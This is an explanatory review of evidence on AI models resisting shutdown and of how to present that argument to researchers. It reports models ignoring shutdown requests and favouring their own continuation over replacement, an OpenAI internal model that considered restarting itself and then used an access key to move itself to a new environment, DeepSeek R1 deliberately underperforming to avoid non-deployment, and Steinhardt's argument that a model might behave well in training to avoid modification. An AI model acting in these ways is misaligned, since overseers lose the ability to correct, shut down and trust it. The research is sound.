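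Summerfield and colleagues object to tests like Palisade's by comparing them to a prompt that tells a model to recommend dessert A but also mentions that dessert B is better. They consider wavering between the desserts formally equivalent to wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, yet nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. The comparison works well for the original maths test but less well for Grok 4, which often carried on after the prompt had said which instruction took priority.

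Their criticism is also about the evidence. They say current methods can't support strong claims either way, and they want better ones because they take the risk seriously. One objection is that a model capable of blackmail is dangerous whatever its motives. They reply that a fully compliant model is a much smaller problem because people can tell it what to do. They concede that their comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving quickly and the chimpanzees were not.

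Avoiding words like "wants" may matter more to specialists than to the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Descriptions of AI in human terms changed readers' views about as much as neutral versions did on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI. Articles about the dangers of AI did shift readers' views. The experiment measured only immediate effects and didn't test whether human-like language misleads the researchers who use it.

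### Experiments with better controls

Summerfield's colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since tried to do better. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The team varied 12 features of the situation independently of one another. Six were strategic, such as a threat of replacement, and should matter to a system reasoning about its goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

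Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. Threatening the model did not have one of the largest effects, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive. Most consistently, more capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals, although Järviniemi and colleagues found large differences between individual models.

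Järviniemi and colleagues also tackled a problem that a presenter may not notice. At first they typically saw no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. Searching like this can produce a false result. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time whether or not anything threatens it. If a researcher writes 20 scenarios that include a threat and runs each one 20 times, there is about a 79% chance that the model will misbehave at least three times in one of them. If the researcher then removes the threat from that scenario and runs it again, the count will probably fall back towards one in 20, and the threat will seem to have tripled the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

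Another control is to swap the model's role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to upgrade an AI system. Each model faced each decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement always had the better average score, by up to five percentage points. The team counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when assigned that role, but recommended switching when assigned the role of the replacement.

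More than 40% of the time, 13 of the 23 models made different choices as the system in use than as its replacement. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inconsistency was greatest when the two systems' scores were close. In a neutral role, the models' choices agreed more with those they made as the replacement, so the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they were the system in use.

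This is better evidence than a single dramatic conversation, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a model just argues for whichever side its prompt assigns, as a lawyer would. The neutral role doesn't test this because it removes the assigned side as well as the threat. A better test would have the model represent one of two competing printers, where nobody's survival is at stake. A low rate is also hard to interpret. With real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it, so Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its low score may reflect excessive deference.

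### Results on 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study and the one that most directly addresses the ambiguity objection. The researchers include Elliott Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorem. They took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. In the main tests, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

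They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set, they hid shutdown requests in files or data that the model read during its work, and the model was supposed to ignore them. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to obey, and the number of hidden requests, out of 32, that stopped it.

| Model | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check | Stopped by hidden requests |
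|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A single rate of ignored shutdown requests can be misleading. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests it couldn't verify, none of those it could, and nearly all the hidden ones. An agent that stops whenever some text tells it to is easy to sabotage, so some apparent resistance may be sensible caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeyed a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones.

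Caution doesn't explain every failure to stop. The published percentages imply that in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, about one in 200, a model failed to stop even after the check had confirmed the request. In some of these, the model continued so that it could finish or submit its work first. Others may have been slips. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. When a shutdown request mentioned a token budget (a limit on how much text the model could process), Kimi K3 mistook the request for a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

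Biyani and colleagues also had two other models rate how much each test looked like an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests, which are based on real developers' sessions, scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of genuine use. Tests based on benchmarks scored 0.95 or more. This suggests that the SWE-chat tests are fairly realistic, although the tested models may have detected cues that the judges missed.

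The study has two important gaps. It measures whether a model stops when asked, so a model that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score. It also tests only goals given in prompts and recorded sessions, not goals acquired in training.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that nobody had set up as a test. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat channel that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't regard this as misalignment, but said that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The case is a counterexample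 to the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived tests. But it is a single anecdote, and we can't estimate how common the behaviour is without knowing how many models learned of a shutdown and did nothing.

### How far the results generalise

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. His theoretical objections are to the further claim that systems will resist shutdown in ways that would end in catastrophe, and he gives four reasons why Palisade's experiment doesn't support that claim either.

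- The models weren't doing anything that could cause significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks.
- Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

The point about harm is still strong, because the 2026 tests mostly involved unfinished software and invented office decisions. Migliarini and colleagues found that the bias persisted when the old system was a known security risk, but a security risk is very far from an existential catastrophe.

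The objection about a single study is weaker now that other researchers have found related behaviour with different tasks and models. The newer results also complicate the point about Grok 4. In *ShutdownMod*, Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models when it could verify a request, while Qwen 3.8 27B was the least compliant on two of the three sets of tasks. The problem occurs in models from more than one company, and a later model may behave quite differently from an earlier one.

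Clearer instructions help a great deal. But Thorstad relies here on a study that left out Grok 4, and Biyani and colleagues found occasional failures even when a model had confirmed a plain request to stop. One failure in 200 may be trivial for a chatbot, but if a company had to stop a million agents at once, the same rate would leave 5,000 running. Nobody knows whether the rate from these tests would apply in that case.

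### Presenting a result

Machine learning researchers will probably ask first about an experiment's prompt, cognitive scientists about the control condition, and philosophers about the step from one test to a general claim. A presenter can prepare for these questions by covering the following points in order before drawing a conclusion.

1. **The prompt.** Show the exact wording, and say whether it told the model which instruction comes first. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a guide that Rajamanoharan and Nanda supervised, recommends checking whether clearer priorities make the behaviour disappear. It also recommends checking whether the scenario gives the model both a bad action and a reason for taking it.

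2. **The control condition.** Say what changed between the two versions, including anything that changed by accident. The guide describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly at arithmetic in 59.3% of runs, after reading that models scoring above 50% wouldn't be deployed. Two rewritten versions cut this to 6.5% and 4.2%, which the guide attributes to clearer instructions. But the rewriting also marked the passage about deployment as meant only for developers, or moved it to a list of past changes. R1 may simply have paid less attention to the threat. *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls careful changes to the prompt by far the most effective way to check a motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change actually altered.

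3. **The number of models and trials.** Give the results for every model, including those that complied, and say how many scenarios the researchers tried before they found the behaviour. As the UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out, deliberately searching for bad behaviour doesn't tell anyone how common it is in ordinary use.

4. **The rival explanation.** State it before a listener does, and describe a result that would distinguish it from yours.

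The conclusion should describe what the model did. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), for example, describes a choice to stay on as "self-preservation-like" but adds that it doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

A presenter could describe Palisade's experiment like this:

Thirteen models worked through maths problems until they received a notice that their next request would shut them down. The three most capable carried on in about nine trials out of ten. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, two of them nearly always did, but the third still resisted in 72% of trials. In a similar test, another team eliminated the resistance in three models, though not in that one, by telling them that shutdown took priority and explaining how to comply. Conflicting instructions probably explain most of the resistance.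 The experiment shows that some models will put a task ahead of a shutdown notice, especially when nobody has told them which matters more, but it doesn't show that they have a drive to survive.

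## Choosing the text, the speaker and the framing

There is little evidence on what to give people to read, who should speak and how to begin. Most of it comes from a reading test with about 28 researchers and from one doctoral student's notes on his own conversations. Neither measured whether anyone understood the shutdown argument better afterwards.

### Eight introductions and 28 readers

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested eight introductions to AI safety on randomly selected authors from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The same 28 to 30 people read or watched all eight. They rated each one from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

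| Overall rank | Introduction | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, first four posts of a blog series | 3rd |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk about the interviews with AI researchers | 7th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay addressed to language researchers | 2nd |
| 4 | John Schulman, answers to common arguments about alignment | 8th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of myths and moonshine* | 1st |
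| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on research directions in alignment | 6th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, essay on why aligning deep learning systems could be hard | 5th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4th |

Steinhardt ranked first for liking, informativeness and agreement. Carlsmith, a philosopher, ranked last for liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. In written comments, readers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative".

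Gates and Burns concluded that the introductions effective altruists like may not work well for machine learning researchers, who prefer technical material by people in their own field. That is plausible, but the ranking only weakly supports it. Gates isn't a machine learning researcher and came second, while Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, came sixth.

The gap between the top two, Steinhardt and Gates, could easily be chance. Steinhardt's mean score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that if readers liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would turn up 29% of the time. This calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people gave both. A comparison within each person would be more sensitive, but the gap would still fall short of the usual 5% threshold unless the two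 sets of scores correlated above about 0.73. The commenter expected clearer differences between Steinhardt and the lower-ranked authors.

The fixed order is a more serious problem. The times that Gates and Burns gave add up to three and a half hours for the whole list, and the three lowest-ranked introductions were the fourth, fifth and sixth that people read. Those three may have been the worst, but readers may also have been getting tired, or may have disliked Carlsmith's talk and still been annoyed when they reached the next two. Steinhardt's posts may also have made readers less receptive to Carlsmith, a philosopher whose talk came next, because they describe a style of argument called "Philosophy" that most machine learning researchers distrust. Giving each reader the introductions in a random order would have mostly solved this problem.

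Readers also saw the authors' names, so they may have taken a sentence seriously from a well-known computer scientist that they would have found speculative from a stranger. Gates also asked people to rate Gates's own talk.

Nobody asked the pilot's readers whether they had changed their minds. Liking a text is weak evidence of being persuaded by it, since the best-liked text in Field's reading test had no clearly greater effect on readers' views than the others. A presenter may also see the pilot's result without its sample size. Field mentions the preference for technical material right after describing Gates's interviews with around 100 experts, so a reader could easily think the finding came from that larger group.

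### Steinhardt's route from engineering to philosophy

Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the top-ranked series, *More is Different for AI* (2022), for people who share his starting point. The series distinguishes two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning. The engineering approach is to start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to grow. The philosophy approach is to consider what very advanced systems would do in the limit, using thought experiments even if they sound absurd for any current system.

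An engineer and a philosopher can worry about the same problem for different reasons. The engineer worries about misaligned objectives because of Facebook's recommender system, and the philosopher because of the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They can also disagree about which part of a topic matters. Both care about how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, but the philosopher expects that more data will fix self-driving cars, and worries about situations where people can't supply the right data even in principle. According to Steinhardt, each side tends to think the other's work is largely irrelevant. He put the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophy approach at about 0%.

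Steinhardt's first essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, therefore begins with results that an engineer will accept. In one experiment, after 1,000 steps, networks trained on small mathematical problems got every training example right but almost every new example wrong. After about 100,000 steps their accuracy on new examples rose sharply, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first 50,000 steps would have predicted continued failure. Steinhardt dates four such shifts in the field to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and argues that engineers who take trends seriously should notice that trends are breaking more and more often.

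Four examples that Steinhardt picked himself are weak evidence of a trend, and he admits that selection and recency may have affected the list. A commenter correctly objected that all his evidence comes from the engineering side and shows at most that sudden changes are hard to predict. The failure of extrapolation doesn't imply that thought experiments do better, and Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming they did. He thought most researchers gave about 95% of the weight to data and 5% to philosophy, and he wanted something closer to half and half, though his own split was 70 to 30.

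The second essay, *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, considers three things to compare future systems with. The first is current systems, but this comparison will miss whatever is new. The second is humans, but comparisons with people are more persuasive than their track record justifies. The third is a perfect optimiser, the machine in the original shutdown and utility-function arguments. Steinhardt values this comparison because its errors differ from those of the other two. He also thinks it ignores most of what is known about neural networks, and that thought experiments are good at identifying a problem but bad at providing the details an engineer needs to solve it.

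*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, the third essay, is the first to make an argument like the one about shutdown. Steinhardt asks the reader to suppose, unrealistically, that a model in training is already a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own. Training changes the model whenever it acts on that goal instead of doing what the designers reward.

A model that plans ahead has a reason to avoid modification, just as the coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. In an invented example, the model gains 1, by its own measure, each time it acts on its own goal, and nothing when it does what the designers want. If it acts on its goal at once, an update removes the goal and it gains 1 in total. If it behaves well for ten rounds of training, it can pursue its goal for 100 rounds after release. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, waiting is worth about 57.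 If each round counts for only half as much as the one before, waiting is worth about 0.002, so the model acts on its goal immediately and training corrects it.

Steinhardt writes that he found this "pretty crazy and implausible" when he first heard it, because machine learning systems were bad at long-term planning and didn't understand their own training. He came to discount that reaction because both abilities are useful and so likely to appear. He still has other doubts, because it isn't clear why a model would come to optimise any reward function, an honestly aligned model would do just as well in training, and complicated stories about the future are nearly always wrong. He expects something similar to happen, but with many details different, and turns this into questions for experiments, such as how much more easily a network can fool a supervisor who has five seconds to think than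 one who has two or thirty minutes.

This is a good model for a talk because Steinhardt voices the listener's objections and says which of them he still holds. It is also dated, because a presenter in late 2026 no longer needs to ask an audience to imagine systems that plan over long tasks or reason about how a grader will score them. The presenter can use that time to discuss Steinhardt's remaining doubts.

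### One student's hundred conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) while he was a doctoral student in Germany. His advice draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students, ranging from short chats at a poster to invited talks.

He recommends opening with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control a system or see how it works inside, and leaving out extinction unless someone asks. When he began with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously. He thought this was reasonable, because he is sceptical himself when someone says fertiliser will end civilisation and he can't think of a mechanism. Opening with the word "alignment" didn't work either, and many listeners took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical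 AI.

He used the best system his listeners already knew as his example. He asked them to consider how good GPT-3 was and how fast such models were improving, and then what might go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or could control the resulting models. That was often enough to make people think somebody should work on the problem.

His rule was "Explain don't convince". At first he tried to persuade people to change their research, which made nearly every conversation feel like a failure and left him less willing to listen to criticism. He compares having someone try to persuade you to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Later he explained why some people think the problem matters and let listeners draw their own conclusions. He also found that academics took a paper seriously, even without peer review, but tended not to take a blog post seriously, so they may not take Steinhardt's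 blog series seriously either.

People often asked Hobbhahn how they could contribute, and some of Gates's interviewees likewise wanted a specific research problem. Hobbhahn suggested work close to what they already did, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning. But he noticed that some would rather relabel their current project as safety research than change it, and he admits doing this himself. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything different.

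All this is one person's experience. Hobbhahn didn't record the conversations, compare two openings on similar listeners or check later what people remembered. He found the few professors he talked to more dismissive than students. He thought the conversations had become easier over three years, and listed his own improvement, his higher status and lower standards among the possible reasons.

A technical opening can also make a strong claim. One of the pitches he lists is that machine learning systems have an incentive to deceive once they are powerful enough to understand that they are in training. This pitch doesn't mention extinction, but it is disputed, and Steinhardt needed a whole essay to state and qualify it. Getting a listener to accept it because it sounds like computer science is not much fairer to them than opening with extinction.

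In a later comment on the post, Hobbhahn said that over the previous year he had spoken to few academics but to more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He found people much more receptive, and said it is "quite intuitively scary" to hear that someone is building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it. He guessed that fewer than one in ten did anything about it.

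The blunter message seemed to work, but the audience and the year had both changed. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, goes further and says that people were wrong to advise his campaign group to talk about current issues instead of extinction. The group has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have backed its campaign. Alfour is a campaigner describing his own success, with no comparison group, and a politician deciding whether to support a campaign has a very different task from a researcher checking an argument. His account is still a reason not to treat "never mention extinction" as a general rule.

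### Who should speak

The readers in the pilot asked to hear from AI researchers, perhaps for their expertise, or perhaps because they wanted someone they could trust to have no other agenda. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that trust is a large part of the reason. In it, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, says academics have traditionally regarded people worried about existential risk with the suspicion you have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn, who is himself worried about existential risk, had made almost the same comparison.

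Some of the suspicion has specific causes. Language researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community ignore the main academic venues and rediscover existing methods. Much of the community's funding comes from a small group of donors, and many of its researchers are friends, colleagues or partners. Transformer notes that its own main funder is perhaps the best known of those donors. A listener who knows about these ties can reasonably wonder whether ten people who accept the shutdown argument checked it independently or picked it up from each other.

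Suspicion of AI safety has also eased. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to one training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. A presenter can't assume that an audience sees the subject as fringe.

If there is a choice, it makes sense to pick a speaker who has published in the listeners' field, because that person knows which examples they will find silly. An outside speaker can partly make up for not being from the field by citing its existing work and saying who is paying for the talk. Hobbhahn learned about useful research on robustness and interpretability from the academics he was trying to inform. We don't know whether the speaker's name matters more than the content, but someone could test this by giving two groups of readers the same text under different names.

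### A text people like may leave out the argument

A reader of the pilot pointed out that the two introductions that were perhaps most direct about existential risk, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, were among the least popular. If so, presenters who choose by popularity may end up with texts that omit the claim in dispute. For example, nearly every machine learning researcher would agree with an essay saying only that trained systems sometimes fail unexpectedly, and they could all give it a 7 without having a view on whether a system might resist being switched off.

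The pilot only partly supports this. Steinhardt's introduction mentions an existential threat only as a belief of the philosophy side, but his third essay contains the argument about a model that behaves well to avoid modification. The runner-up, Gates's talk, is a clearer counterexample. Gates defines existential risk as "the death of all humanity", quotes Russell's line about the coffee robot, and argues that people may get only one chance to align a general AI system if it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Gates then invites the audience to judge the reasoning and reports what other researchers said about it. The readers did complain about fear and existential risk, but they evidently tolerated both in that talk.

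Choosing a text for its appeal causes another problem, even if the text leaves nothing out. If a presenter tries ten versions of a talk and keeps the one that audiences like best, their approval is no evidence that the argument is sound, because the procedure works just as well for a false argument. Choosing this way can also hide mistakes. "Too speculative" was a fair criticism of much that people said about shutdown in 2022, and a presenter who only learns to avoid provoking that criticism misses a chance to correct the argument.

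Another commenter on the pilot made a similar point, warning against the "risky presupposition" that the arguments are right and only the framing needs work. Many of the readers seemed to know the basic ideas and reject them, and the commenter wanted to know why. Gates replied that the interviews covered some of the reasons, and that disagreement was unsurprising because a selfish person might rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. But selfishness doesn't explain why someone would think the argument is invalid, since a selfish person could accept it and carry on as before.

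The better defence of careful framing is that choosing the order of your points isn't deceptive. Teachers start from what their students know, and a presenter who begins with reward hacking and reaches shutdown half an hour later needn't have said anything false. If a sceptic did the same with you, starting with points you readily accept and giving you time to consider them before reaching a conclusion you dislike, you would probably think that considerate.

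This defence fails if the conclusion never arrives, or if the presenter later counts everyone who agreed about reward hacking as a supporter of the shutdown argument. The simplest precaution is to write the disputed claim down in one sentence before choosing a text. If the text doesn't contain the claim, the presenter has to supply it. It also helps to warn the audience at the start:

> I'll begin with a problem you have probably seen in your own work. Then I'll argue that something similar could make a capable system hard to switch off. Many researchers accept the first part but reject the second, so I'd most like your criticism there.

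If Hobbhahn's experience is typical, some listeners will lose interest on hearing this. But those who stay will know which step of the argument to challenge, and a presenter who wants to inform people should accept a somewhat smaller or less friendly audience.

### Three audiences

A paper is probably the best thing to send a vision researcher. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) organises the subject around four research problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. It wasn't among the eight introductions in the pilot, so we can only guess how researchers would rate it, but it offers the concrete problems that people kept asking for, and Steinhardt and Schulman are co-authors.

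The talk can open with a network that confidently mislabels an unusual image, but the risk is that the discussion will stay on that kind of error. Mislabeling an image doesn't show why a system would resist being switched off, so the presenter has to say that the next step concerns systems that plan, and show an experiment in which an agent carried on after a request to stop. If the listener doubts that such systems will ever be capable enough to matter, Steinhardt's first essay addresses that doubt more directly than any text about shutdown does.

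Steinhardt's third essay suits a reinforcement learning theorist better than a general introduction does, because it states its assumptions and a theorist can work out what happens when one of them fails. The presenter can put the essay's ten rounds of training on a whiteboard and ask at what discount rate the model stops waiting. The essay leaves open how training would produce a model with a separate goal in the first place. One commenter who found the argument hard to follow got stuck at this point, and complained that the essay had too little connection to real training. It is best to raise this gap before the theorist does, and to follow the essay with evidence about what trained agents pursue. The presenter can leave out extinction until the theorist asks what would follow if the argument were right, but should then answer directly.

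The pilot's ranking is no guide to choosing a text for a sceptical philosopher, because its readers were machine learning conference authors. They ranked Carlsmith's talk last, but it may be the right choice for a philosopher, who will want to see the whole argument and its premises and is unlikely to mind that it sounds like philosophy. A gentle technical opening would probably do harm, because the philosopher will notice that the controversial premise is missing and wonder why. The presenter should send one of Thorstad's criticisms along with the talk and ask which of Carlsmith's premises the philosopher would reject first.

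## Checking whether the listener understood or changed their mind

A listener who says "That was really convincing" after the talk may now be able to explain the shutdown argument, find it valid, think a catastrophe more likely than before, or plan to do something about it. Any of these can happen without the others, so a presenter who wants to know what the talk achieved has to ask about each one separately.

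| Outcome | What to ask | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Can restate the argument | "How would someone who believes this explain it?" | Accepting a slogan about coffee as an explanation |
| Finds it valid | "Does the conclusion follow from the premises? Which premises do you accept?" | Treating these as one question |
| Changes a probability | The same question before and after, about a defined event and date | Asking only afterwards |
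| Changes what they do | "What have you done differently?", some months later | Counting intentions |

The two questions in the second row matter because philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false, while most other people use "valid" to mean something closer to "right".

### Telling a misunderstanding from a disagreement

It's best to ask for the restatement first. Asking how a believer would explain the argument lets sceptics answer without seeming to concede anything.

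Two listeners might both say that the coffee robot wouldn't resist being switched off. When the presenter asks them to restate the argument, Anna says, "You think machines will come to fear death, as animals do." Ben says, "The robot can't deliver coffee when it's off, so it gains by stopping anyone from using the switch. But its designers will make it care more about obeying." Anna has misunderstood the argument, while Ben understands it but thinks that c, the weight against disabling the switch, is large.

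Some listeners can repeat Russell's line about the coffee without following the reasoning, so it helps to ask about a case they haven't heard. Suppose the robot has delivered its only coffee and has no other goal. Does it still have a reason to protect its off switch? What if it expects another order tomorrow? Someone who understood the argument will say no to the first question and yes to the second. Someone who remembers only that "AI resists shutdown" will probably say yes to both.

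Once a listener can restate the argument, the presenter can ask, "What could you learn that would change your mind?" The presenter should answer the same question and restate the listener's objection until the listener agrees with the wording.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the best recent source for measured changes in listeners' probability estimates. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

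In surveys before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one.

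| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because they had more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard many new arguments may have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result. The drop among self-rated experts comes from two people.

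The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About half worked outside academia, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. A presenter preparing for a computer science seminar can learn very little from their reaction.

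There was no control group either. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift, meaning that the observed changes are 3,734 times as likely if 83% of those who change their answer move up as they are if only half do. This is strong evidence that the changes weren't random, but a good argument, an engaging speaker or pressure to agree could have produced them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible pressure, which anonymous answers only partly remove. They were also the moderator and the speaker, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

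Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. They may be right, but they didn't test whether anyone understood the argument, and an hour with a fluent speaker can make people more confident without making them better informed. Because Kestin and Soares matched each person's answers, they could count how many people moved in each direction, which the Munk debate's vote totals couldn't show.

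### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer discussion can produce even less agreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, some of whom had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

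The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held hour-long video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, and the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

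Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, participants named the best three arguments on each side, and each group described the other side's case largely as that side had written it. Some sceptics listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern. One understood the arguments for it but, like Ben, thought that such thought experiments deserve "a high degree of skepticism", a view that further explanation would not change.

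The test was fairly easy, though, since someone can write "alignment is hard" without being able to say why. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and didn't directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them, but some participants volunteered that it hadn't.

### Which cruxes would matter

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold,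 to 1%.

But even this crux would settle very little. Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant whose estimates were 22.7 points apart. If testers found these abilities, both would become more worried and the gap would *grow* to 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. The pair's combined forecast for such a finding was about 22%, so the expected gap is

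0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before.

Two other questions matter to anyone presenting the shutdown argument to researchers in other fields. One was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence by 2030. The other was whether at least 40% of a panel of evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation. Neither answer would change either group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Before describing an experiment to a sceptic, it's therefore worth asking whether the result would matter to them.

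People are also poor judges of what would change their minds. In one question, participants imagined two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a later version of the question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially because of the attention policymakers gave AI that spring. A presenter should let a listener think overnight about what would change their mind, and treat the answer as a guess.

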